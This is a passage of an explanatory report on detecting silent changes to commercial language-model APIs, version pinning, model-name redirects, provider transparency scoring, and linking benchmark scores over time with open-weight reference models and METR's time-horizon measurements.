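The result for OpenAI's own API is a test of the company's 2023 claim that its API models were static. The researchers found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which they watched from June to December 2025. But they observed the endpoints for only 6.9 years in total. Even if we treat the endpoints as independent, finding no changes in that time is compatible at the 95% level with a true rate of up to 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, about four in ten models would change at least once during a fourteen-month lifespan. The study therefore moderately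 supports the claim, but only for changes large enough to trigger the rule.

### How to interpret an alarm

A positive result shows that the service's outputs have changed, but not why. In December 2025, the monitor built by Leshin and colleagues, which sends 800 short requests per check, flagged a model hosted by Parasail. Parasail confirmed that one of its machines had failed and that the company had switched to another hardware supplier. One of the 37 changes in the log-probability study looks superficial, since the written form of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. A strong result in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* came from a missing space at the start of each answer.

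Detecting a change also does not show that the model has become better or worse. When Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on programming problems, differences in one explained only about 39% of the variation in the other (R² = 0.392). Two services sometimes wrote very different answers that were almost all wrong, so their accuracy was similar. More sensitive tests will more often detect changes that have no practical effect on a benchmark score.

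Chauvin and colleagues suggest running a cheap test first and investigating more fully if it detects a change. A paired benchmark would suit the second step, since it can show which kinds of question the model now answers differently. But the old model can no longer be queried by then, so researchers need to have saved its benchmark answers along with its results on the cheap test.

The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that a model has not changed. The log-probability study compared neighbouring days, so it could miss a gradual change over several weeks. It could also miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, 24 hourly checks would have had about a 17% chance of reaching a faulty server at least once. A change to a safety filter might never affect the answer to the prompt "x". A dishonest provider could even recognise such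 an odd prompt and keep answering it with the old model, at some risk to its reputation.

All these methods need a baseline from before the change. For a closed model, somebody must have saved answers at the time, because nobody can collect them afterwards. In the invented example, the group that reran test 1 could not tell whether the service had changed or the published 62% was wrong. If the original researchers had also saved 250 answers to short multiple-choice prompts in 2025, at a cost of a few cents, the group rerunning the test could have asked the same prompts again. A clear mismatch would point to a change in the service, while a match would make a wholesale replacement of the model unlikely and give the group a reason to look for a mistake in the original 62%.

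## What version pinning fixes and what it leaves open

Researchers who save a baseline can find out afterwards that a model has changed. They can also prevent some changes from affecting their results by pinning the version, which means requesting a named snapshot instead of an alias. This takes one line of code, but how much it fixes depends on what the provider changes while keeping the snapshot's name the same.

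### From a name to a running system

An alias in a researcher's code points to a snapshot, the snapshot's name refers to particular weights, and the provider runs those weights inside a larger system of routing, filters and standing instructions. Pinning removes the alias by naming the snapshot directly. The researcher still relies on the provider to keep the same weights under that name and to leave the surrounding system unchanged.

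Providers say that the model behind an alias will change. Google Cloud says its auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model of their kind. But a snapshot name is supposed to refer to the same model until that model is retired. Anthropic promises this for its snapshot names, with or without a date.

Outsiders know least about the system around the weights. An API response usually includes the name of the model that produced it, but the provider supplies that name, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check it.

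It can be unclear whether a model name is pinned. In May 2026, Google Cloud's table of aliases listed `gemini-2.0-flash` as an alias for the snapshot `gemini-2.0-flash-001`, so researchers could choose between them. But the same table listed `gemini-2.5-pro` as both the alias and the stable version it pointed to. Researchers couldn't tell from the name whether it would keep pointing to Gemini 2.5 Pro or switch to a successor.

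### What pinning achieves

Suppose a group ran the same test every month from February to June 2026 using Google's alias `gemini-flash-latest`. According to Google's release notes, the alias pointed to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash from 21 January and to Gemini 3.5 Flash from 19 May, so the February and June scores would come from different models. Google announced both switches, but a reader who saw only the scores and the alias would not know about them. If the group had requested `gemini-3-flash-preview` by name, the May switch would not have affected its results.

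Pinning also lets later researchers know which version to run. Angermeir and colleagues had to guess which GPT-4 snapshot had produced one of the results they failed to reproduce. With a snapshot name in the paper, they could at least have ruled out the choice of version as the cause.

Some companies also seem to do fairly well at keeping the model behind a pinned name unchanged, as promised. Chauvin and colleagues, for example, found no changes on OpenAI's own API. So pinning is worth doing, and it has almost no downside until the company retires the snapshot.

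Version pinning can't protect a study from faults in the system that serves the model. A researcher who requested `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` in late August 2025 had pinned the model correctly, but Anthropic was misrouting some requests at the time, and theirs could have been among them.

Companies can also run the same model in different ways. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in MXFP4, a four-bit number format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Microsoft's Azure by default applies a content filter to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not. A paper should therefore name the host as well as the snapshot.

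### A dated name that moved

On 4 April 2025 Google released a preview model named `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, after the date 25 March. On 6 May it released a newer preview, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06`, and announced in that day's release notes that the March name would automatically point to the new model. So 32 days after the March model's release, people who had pinned it started getting the May model without changing their code.

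Developers protested on Google's forum in a thread called *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*. They accepted that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change or disappear without notice. But they argued that a date in a model's name means a fixed snapshot everywhere else in the industry, and that Google had never before redirected a dated name. One participant replied that the March model was never stable and that developers should not expect a preview to behave like a stable model.

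Google's rules permitted the change, but researchers who avoided previews would often be unable to test the newest models. For example, Google released the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 17 June, twelve weeks after the first experimental version.

According to one post in the thread, the team behind the benchmark of Aider, a programming tool, had miscalculated the published cost of running the March model and could no longer correct the figure because the model's name now led to a different model. This is a second-hand account, but anyone who found a mistake after 6 May in a test of the March model would have the same problem.

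The redirect was not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, although the developers called it that. Google's release notes tied it to a named version and a date, and the API's responses also disclosed it. One developer posted a response to a request for the March model in which the `model_version` field named the May model. Researchers can compare the requested and returned model names at no cost, and a script that did so would have caught this switch on the first request.

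According to the thread's title, Google formally responded after eight days, but the response did not bring the March model back. Google's release notes show no further change to where the March model's name led until 26 June, when that name and the May preview's name both began to lead to the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google's deprecations list gives 2 December 2025 as the March preview's shutdown date and does not mention either redirect. Anyone using the list to date an old result would think the March model was available for almost seven months longer than it was.

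### Ten releases under one name

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name `deepseek-chat` since May 2024. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten documented releases behind this name in nineteen months, or about one every two months. A paper that gives only "deepseek-chat" and a year could refer to any of about six releases.

DeepSeek also pointed `deepseek-chat` and a second name, `deepseek-coder`, to the same model, DeepSeek V2.5, and kept both names so that existing software would still work. Anyone who then compared the two names on a programming test would have been comparing V2.5 with itself.

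DeepSeek recorded the upgrades in its changelog, so researchers who noted the date of each test can work out which release they used. Abraham and Bucknall cite the case to show that a model can change while its name stays the same. The case shows this only for aliases. Evidence that pinned snapshots change would have to come from repeated measurements like those of Chauvin and colleagues.

### Redirecting requests or letting them fail

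Google now regularly redirects requests for old models to newer ones, and the table lists seven cases. The dates for the first five come from Google's release notes. Those for the redirects of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. An asterisk marks a date that was in the future in early December 2026. The last column shows how far ahead the release notes announced each change.

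| Name | Release | Redirect | New model | Days before redirect | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25` | 4 Apr 2025 | 6 May 2025 | 2.5 Pro preview (05-06) | 32 | 0 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06` | 6 May 2025 | 26 Jun 2025 | 2.5 Pro | 51 | 21 |
| `gemini-3-pro-preview` | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | 3.1 Pro preview | 111 | 11 |
| `gemini-3.5-flash` | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 3.6 Flash | 142 | 0 |
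| `gemini-3.7-flash` | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 3.8 Flash | 56 | 0 |
| `gemini-2.5-pro` | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 3.8 Flash | 532 | 29 |
| `gemini-4-argon` | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026* | 4 Carbon | 63 | 14 |

Google had released the last four as generally available rather than as previews. It uses that category for models that customers can rely on in their products. In June 2026 Google gave no shutdown date for Gemini 3.5 Flash in its list of deprecations and promised advance notice of exact dates. On 8 October it announced the end of Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash in its release notes, with the redirect already in effect. Google may have emailed customers earlier, but a researcher who relied on the release notes had no warning.

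Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted much longer, but its status was hard to follow. Google had listed 16 October 2026 as its shutdown date. On 18 September, Google limited the model to people who had used it before, but said it was "not deprecated" and would remain available until further notice. According to Releasebot, Google deprecated it on 2 November. Since 1 December, requests for it have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from Google's faster and cheaper line.

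Google's use of "shut down" adds to the confusion. Google defines a shut-down model as completely turned off, with its endpoint no longer available, and lists `gemini-3-pro-preview` as shut down on 9 March 2026. But according to that day's release notes, the name now points to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a post on Google's forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked whether requests for a fixed model name would fail after retirement or go to a newer version, which anyone planning a long study needs to know in advance.

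Anthropic's API returns a 404 ("not found") error for requests for retired models. OpenAI likewise sets a shutdown date for each old snapshot. According to Google Cloud, requests for retired Gemini models on its platform typically return a 404 error too. So the same pinned name can stop working on Google Cloud but return another model's answers on Google's other service.

Consider a research group that gives one model the same 500 questions every month. The model always scores about 62%, and its successor would score 70%. If the provider redirects the name between two monthly runs, the group sees a jump of eight points and may report that the model has improved. If the redirect happens after 200 questions of a run, the expected score is

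0.4 × 62 + 0.6 × 70 = 66.8%

and this figure describes neither model. If the successor also happens to score 62%, the series looks perfectly steady although the model has gone.

If requests fail instead of being redirected, the series stops on a known date. With Anthropic's minimum of 60 days' notice, the group can test both models side by side in the last two monthly runs and estimate the gap between them. After a redirect without notice, the group can make this comparison only if it had already tested the successor.

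A badly written script might count a failed request as a wrong answer, although somebody would probably notice. Failed requests also leave gaps in the data, as they did in the study of automated essay marking. These gaps are a smaller problem than data from the wrong model, because researchers know that the data is missing.

Most customers, such as a company with a chatbot, usually prefer answers from a slightly different model to no answers at all, and some redirects do little harm. When Google redirected `gemini-embedding-2-preview`, which turns text into lists of numbers for use in search, to the final version, the new numbers were compatible with the old ones. But one developer in the 2025 thread wanted the old name to stop working, so that he would find out about the change immediately instead of spending hours working out why his app behaved differently.

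For a long-running data series, a failed request is clearly safer than a redirected one. A provider could suit both groups by letting customers specify in each request whether it may be redirected to a successor model. Until then, researchers who use a service that redirects should make their scripts stop whenever the model name in the response differs from the one they requested.

### Nine providers on one scorecard

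Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard covers these practices more systematically. It has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety evaluations. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They also scored seven hosting services on four separate questions.

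One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. The rater recovered earlier versions of a provider's documentation from copies the Internet Archive had saved up to a year before. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently. When every company got zero on a question, the researchers searched again for a counterexample.

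The average was 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8). Cohere scored slightly higher than OpenAI as a percentage, because it has no comparable chatbot and the two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. The individual counts are more informative than the totals, which combine very different things, such as whether software can read the changelog and whether outsiders can identify the model that the company tested.

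| What outsiders can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Release notes or a changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A documented name that researchers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots behind aliases | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
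| The snapshot currently behind the company's chatbot | 0 of 7 |

A version or date in a model's name therefore doesn't guarantee that the name will keep referring to the same model. All nine companies use such names, but only five document one that researchers can pin. Changelogs also cover launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Fewer than half of the companies document changes in the behaviour of existing versions; Abraham and Bucknall put the number at four in their text and three in the accompanying code.

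GPT-5 shows how a well-documented model can still be hard to identify. OpenAI's 40-page safety report gives results for systems called `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the company's API offers snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The report does not match its system names to API snapshots, so researchers who find a different refusal rate on the API can't tell whether they tested the same version.

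Anthropic came closest to making this connection. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. But some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest result makes sense for estimating the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model customers use.

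With only one rater, a count of five might be four or six. The zeros are more reliable because a single counterexample would have overturned them, and the researchers looked for one. The zeros support part of the sceptic's fourth premise, that outsiders have no reliable way to verify that a closed model is unchanged. But the scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score is not evidence that a company secretly changes its models.

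### Hashes and trusted hardware

Replicate, one of the seven hosting services, has a stronger kind of version name. It identifies each version of a model by a *content hash*, a short string calculated from the version's files. Changing even one character in a file changes the hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available under their hashes, so a researcher can record the hash with a test result and request the same version later.

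Abraham and Bucknall write that the hash lets an evaluator verify that the two versions are identical. This is true if Replicate runs the files the hash describes. Anyone who can download the files can recalculate the hash, but doing so doesn't prove which files produced a particular answer. For a closed model, outsiders could only compare hashes reported by the provider.

Reported hashes would still help. If a developer published the hash of the weights in its safety report and returned a hash with every API response, researchers could match each result to an evaluation, as La Malfa and colleagues wanted. An honest provider would also notice if it loaded the wrong version by mistake. A provider that wanted to deceive researchers would have to report a false hash, which a court or regulator with access to its servers could check.

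*Remote attestation* would reduce the need for trust. It relies on a chip with a secret signing key that the provider can't read or copy. In principle it would work like this:

1. The provider loads the model into a protected area of the chip's memory.
2. The chip calculates a hash of what the provider has loaded and signs it with the secret key.
3. The researcher checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the one in the safety report.
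4. The researcher's request travels over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, so the provider can't pass it to a different model on the way.

The researcher would then have to trust the chip maker and the chip's security instead of the provider's word. None of the nine companies documents such a mechanism for outsiders.

The provider would also have to decide what the hash covers. None of Anthropic's three faults in 2025 involved new training, so a hash of the weights alone would have stayed the same throughout. A hash that also covered the serving software would have changed when Anthropic rewrote its code for choosing words. But it would also change after every harmless update, and researchers would have to check each time whether the update mattered. Separate hashes for the weights, software and system prompt would at least show which of them had changed.

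### Disclosure rules and permission to test

Many changes have nothing to do with the weights, so Abraham and Bucknall also want rules about which ones providers must disclose. The European Union's AI Act and similar frameworks use phrases such as "substantial modification", but they rarely define how much a model's behaviour has to change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three tests, or triggers, each with its own duty:

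- **Capability trigger:** if a model's benchmark results or refusals shift by more than a set amount, or it gains a dangerous capability, the provider must evaluate it again in full.
- **Drift trigger:** if its answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount, the provider must update the documentation.
- **Component trigger:** if the provider changes a part of the surrounding system, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing, it must record the change in a log within a fixed time.

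The component trigger would help measurement most, because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement about how much behaviour has changed. With a dated log, researchers can divide their results into those from before and after a change. An entry for Anthropic's routine traffic change on 29 August 2025 would probably have meant nothing to them at first, but it would have given them a date to check once scores began to look odd.

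But a provider can log only the changes it knows about. Anthropic, for example, did not know that its rewritten code sometimes dropped the most probable word. The drift trigger could in principle catch such faults, but one that affects few requests might stay below the threshold, and Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative thresholds.

Providers could also learn to keep a model stable on the test prompts while it changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones. Rotation makes cheating harder but makes one month's results less comparable with the next. A fixed set of secret prompts would keep the results comparable, though a provider that receives the same prompts every month might eventually recognise them.

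Outside tests could also show whether the logs are complete. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues matched one change they had detected to an entry in Together AI's changelog. A regulator could make the same comparison and ask a provider about any detected change that is missing from its log.

Such testing may breach a provider's terms of service. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, by prohibiting use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these rules could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

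That probably overstates the legal obstacle for academics. Researchers have published thousands of papers that test commercial models, and an independent group that measures drift isn't building a competitor. In the one enforcement case that Abraham and Bucknall describe, Anthropic cut off its rival OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause about competing products. Benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. A vague clause may still discourage a small group, especially one that depends on the same provider for its other research.

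Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose a *safe harbour*, a legal guarantee that protects people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. If they had to give notice before testing, the provider could take special care with their requests, and the results might no longer describe the service ordinary customers get.

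## Open-weight reference models and the linking of scores over time

Disclosure rules and permission to test would not keep a retired model available, but a researcher who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it. Researchers could choose a few such models, store them with their software and settings, and run them on every important new test for years. A model kept for this purpose is a *reference model*, and a group of them is a *panel*.

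In the invented example, model A took test 1 in 2025 and model B took test 2 in 2026. If three reference models had taken both tests, their scores would show how much harder test 2 was. Researchers could then estimate how A would have done on test 2, even after its developer had retired it. *Linking* means placing scores from different tests on one scale, using models that took both.

### What to put in the archive

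Besides the weights, an archive would need the software that runs them, the number format, the system prompt, the temperature, any tools the model may use and the code that scores its answers. It should also include the model's answers to a few hundred fixed prompts, so that someone who installs the model in 2035 can check that it still behaves as it did.

Four families of open-weight models are obvious candidates.

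| Family | Developer | What anyone can download | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | EleutherAI, a non-profit research group | Weights from 154 stages of training per model, training data and code | Small models from 2023 with no training in following instructions |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | Weights, including intermediate stages, training data and code | Fewer published scores than Llama or Qwen |
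| Llama | Meta | Weights | No training data, and a licence with conditions |
| Qwen | Alibaba | Weights, mostly under permissive licences | No training data |

Many studies have already used Llama and Qwen, so a panel that included them would connect to a large number of old results. Researchers can search the training data of Pythia and OLMo for a test's questions to find out whether a good score could come from memorization. No model archived in 2025, whatever its family, can have memorized a test written in 2026, so running old models on the new test is safer than running B on the old one.

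EleutherAI built Pythia mainly to study how models develop during training, so a panel would give it a second use. In *The benefits of open-source AI*, Blankvoort (2026) recommends that researchers keep their own copies of open models, citing the loss of Codex as an example. That would let each group repeat its own experiments. A panel requires more coordination, because different groups would have to run the same models on tests created after the models were chosen. Pozzobon and colleagues applied the same idea to a scoring tool when they advised HELM to rescore a fixed set of texts whenever it added a model.

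### Putting two tests on one scale

Linking needs a rule that connects a model's score to its ability and to the difficulty of the test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simple one to combine 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C_m is the ability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. When they are equal, the model scores 50%. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise with ability. It is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions, because a small gain in ability then lets a model answer only a few more of them.

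The formula is easier to use after turning it round:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α_b (C_m − D_b)

The left side is the *log-odds* of the score. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 73% has log-odds of about 1.

The scores alone do not determine the numbers on this scale. Adding 5 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling every slope while halving every ability and difficulty also leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore fix the scale by convention, giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, Claude 3 Opus 1.67 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65.

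A convention like this is not enough if no model took both tests. We could then add 5 to the difficulty of test 2 and to the ability of every model that took it, leave test 1 unchanged, and still predict every score equally well. The votes on Chatbot Arena would have the same problem if the site removed one generation of models before adding the next. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues dropped every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

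Suppose for now that tests 1 and 2 both have a slope of 1. A reference model with ability C has log-odds of C − D₁ on test 1 and C − D₂ on test 2. Subtracting the second from the first gives

(C − D₁) − (C − D₂) = D₂ − D₁

The model's own ability cancels out, so each reference model, strong or weak, gives an estimate of how much harder test 2 is. Here are invented results for three of them.

| Reference model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Log-odds, test 1 | Log-odds, test 2 | Fall |
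|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 40% | 30% | −0.41 | −0.85 | 0.44 |
| R2 | 50% | 42% | 0.00 | −0.32 | 0.32 |
| R3 | 60% | 47% | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.53 |

The average fall is 0.43, so test 2 is about 0.43 units harder. A's 62% on test 1 has log-odds of 0.49. On test 2 its log-odds would be about 0.49 − 0.43 = 0.06, which is a score of 51%. B scored 71%, so it leads A by about 20 points, not the nine the published scores suggested.

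That estimate is uncertain because it averages only three falls, and they differ. The 95% interval for the average runs from 0.18 to 0.68, so A could have scored anywhere from 45% to 58%, and B's lead could be anywhere from 13 to 26 points. Allowing for errors in A's and B's own scores would widen these ranges. Three reference models are enough to show that B is better, but not to measure its lead precisely. Twelve with the same scatter would narrow the range for the lead to between 18 and 21 points.

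Real tests also have different slopes. In that case

log-odds on test 2 = (α₂ / α₁) × log-odds on test 1 + a constant

and the reference models should lie on a straight line when we plot one set of log-odds against the other. Fitting a line to the three models above gives a gradient of 0.90 and puts A at 50% instead of 51%. A's 62% is just outside the panel's range on test 1, so this estimate extends the line a little way beyond the data. For a much stronger model the extension would be longer and riskier, which is a good reason to choose reference models that differ widely in ability.

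### Nine links or one

Researchers can also link tests without a permanent panel by using whatever models are available each year. Models from 2026 connect test 1 to test 2, models from 2027 connect test 2 to test 3, and so on. Connecting test 1 to test 10 takes nine links.

If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, the variances add up, and the error of the whole chain is

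√(9 × 0.1²) = 0.3

A panel that took both test 1 and test 10 would link them directly, with an error of 0.1 units. For a model with an estimated score of 50%, an error of 0.3 units in either direction means a range of 43% to 57%, while an error of 0.1 units means 47.5% to 52.5%.

The comparison assumes that the links' errors are unrelated. If every link erred by 0.1 in the same direction, nine links together would be off by 0.9. This could easily happen, because each year's models may have memorized some of the previous test but not the new one. Every new test would then look harder than it is, and progress would look faster than it was.

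It also assumes that the direct link is as accurate as a link between neighbouring tests. That requires the panel to be unchanged and its models to still be able to answer a reasonable share of the questions in test 10. Both conditions are doubtful over a decade.

### How METR changed its scale

METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, has had to deal with a real change of scale. It reports a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task on which its fitted curve gives the model an even chance of success. Length here means how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out the formula:

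chance of success = σ(β (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is a slope for each model. This is almost the rule that Ho and colleagues use, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But METR gets the difficulty from people rather than from other models, so in principle it could put two sets of tasks on one scale even if no model had done both.

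METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) changed the scale on which METR measures models. METR enlarged its task set from 170 tasks to 228 by adding 73 and removing 15, and it revised 53. It also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute develops. It then re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before.

METR gives three reasons for leaving the others out. Some models were no longer publicly available. Some had been far from the best when they came out, so new scores would hardly have affected the trend. And GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the *scaffold*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR does not say how many models fall under each reason. GPT-2 got no score on the new scale even though its weights have been public for years, which shows that a reference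 model is useful only if someone also maintains the software needed to run it on new kinds of test.

METR did better with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and a March 2023 version of GPT-4. It ran both on the new tasks before OpenAI deprecated the models, though it still used Vivaria.

The table gives the time horizons, in minutes, of seven models that METR published on both scales.

| Model | Old scale | New scale | Change |
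|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old models' horizons fell and the recent models' rose. If the new tasks had been easier or harder by a constant amount, every horizon would have changed by about the same percentage. If METR had rerun only the five newer models and used their average change, a rise of about 23%, to convert the old figures, it would have put the March 2023 version of GPT-4 at 6.6 minutes, almost twice the 3.5 it measured. The confidence intervals are wide, but this is still a good argument for keeping some old models in a panel.

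The change also affected the trend in time horizons. Among models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days on the old scale and every 131 days on the new one, although the two sets of models were not identical. From 2019 onwards, the doubling time is about 196 days on both scales, partly because METR had no new figures for the three oldest models and used the old figures in both calculations.

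METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 let us separate the effect of the software from that of the tasks. The model's horizon was 289 minutes on the old tasks in Vivaria, 270 on the old tasks in Inspect, and 320 on the new tasks in Inspect. Changing the software therefore lowered the estimate by 19 minutes, and changing the tasks raised it by 50. Both figures are imprecise, since METR's interval for the final estimate runs from 170 to 729 minutes.

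On 3 March 2026 METR corrected the estimates again. Its fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task. METR reports that fixing the mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source based on METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, puts the corrected horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours.

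METR has therefore published 289, 320 and about 294 minutes for Opus 4.5. A reader who mixes them can misjudge the size of an improvement. For example, Metavert gives 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 after the correction, which is 20% longer than the corrected figure for Opus 4.5 (about 294 minutes) but only 11% longer than the January figure (320 minutes).

METR could correct the curve from saved results alone, even for o1-preview, but changing the tasks meant running the models again.

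### Old models and hard tests

A new test is usually hard because it is designed to tell the best current models apart, so old models may get almost nothing right. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and its predecessor would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. The log-odds of 0% are minus infinity, so such a score can't be used to estimate how much harder the new test is. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) notes the same weakness in an index built from today's hard benchmarks, where models from 2023 all score low and their order is noisy.

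Even a score slightly above zero is a poor basis for a link. On a test with N independent questions, the standard error of the log-odds is roughly

1 / √(N × s × (1 − s))

where s is the score. With 500 questions this is 0.09 at a score of 50%, 0.32 at 2% and 0.63 at 0.5%, which is only two or three right answers. Now suppose that three reference models all scored about 50% on test 1. If they also score 50% on test 10, their average gives a direct link with an error of about 0.07. If they score 2%, the error is 0.19. At 0.5% it is 0.37, and the chain of nine links, with its error of 0.3, would be the better choice.

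How soon a reference model reaches this point depends on the test's slope. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units of ability a year. If the best model scores 50% on a new test with a slope of 3, a model one year behind would score 16%, a model two years behind 4%, and a model three years behind less than 1%. With a slope of 1, the model three years behind would still score 16%.

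So a panel chosen once and kept permanently would not work for long on steep tests. It would be better to add a new open-weight model every year and keep running the old ones for as long as they score measurably above zero. If each model remained useful for three years, connecting tests nine years apart would take three links instead of nine. With the same error of 0.1 per link, the total error would be about 0.17, which keeps most of the advantage of a permanent panel.

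Test designers can also help by including easy questions. METR's tasks take humans from about one second to more than 20 hours, so METR can place GPT-4 (under four minutes) and Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) on the same scale.

Easy tasks can distort the results of strong models. METR took the results of Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The fitted logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very easy task. When the model does fail a few, the curve flattens to fit them, which moves the 50% point that defines the time horizon towards longer tasks. One remedy is to cap the predicted chance of success at, say, 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on a trivial task has less effect on the fit.

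A panel of reference models can show how hard a test is, but it cannot supply the harder questions needed when a test becomes too easy for the newest models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, because the set contains so few tasks of that length.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best models are closed, so a panel of open-weight models cannot include them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed ones by an average of four months on its Capabilities Index. The gap is about 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI earlier estimated the gap at three months and 7 points.

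The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have seen, and concludes that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap on a private test may also depend on the kind of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a visual and spatial reasoning benchmark about assembling IKEA furniture.

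A lag of this size hardly matters for linking, because a reference model only has to get a fair share of the questions right on both tests. At 0.55 units a year, a four-month lag is about 0.18 units and an eight-month lag about 0.37. On a test with a slope of 3 where the best closed model scores 50%, an open model four months behind would score about 37% and one eight months behind about 25%, both high enough for linking.

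The open-weight panel connects new results with older ones. The lag would be a serious objection if the panel were meant to replace tests of closed models, but anyone who wants to know what the most capable system can do today still has to test that system.

### Better prompts and tools

A model's score can rise while its weights stay the same, because people learn to write better prompts or build better scaffolds. This can distort the link between two tests. Suppose the three reference models in the example took test 1 with a simple prompt and test 2 with a new scaffold that adds 0.2 units. Their average fall would be 0.23 instead of 0.43, and test 2 would look easier than it is. A's estimated score would rise from 51% to 56%, and B's lead would shrink from about 20 points to 15.

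When METR switched its software from Vivaria to Inspect, it ran five models on its old tasks in both systems, in effect using the models as temporary references. GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 minutes to 78. For both models, METR found a statistically significant difference in success on the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, although by the same test that could be chance. A change of scaffold can therefore affect some models more than others, and subtracting a fixed amount would not correct for it.

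The scaffold could be archived with the weights and never changed, but it may then be impossible to run new tests on the panel, as the case of GPT-2 suggests. A model whose archived setup gives it only plain text cannot operate a web browser.

Researchers could instead run each reference model twice on a new test, once with the archived setup and once with the best current one. The archived run keeps the series consistent. The difference between the runs measures how much prompting and tools have improved, which could otherwise easily be mistaken for progress in the models. If only the current setup works on the new test, researchers have to rerun the old test with it too, so that the reference models are tested under the same conditions both times.

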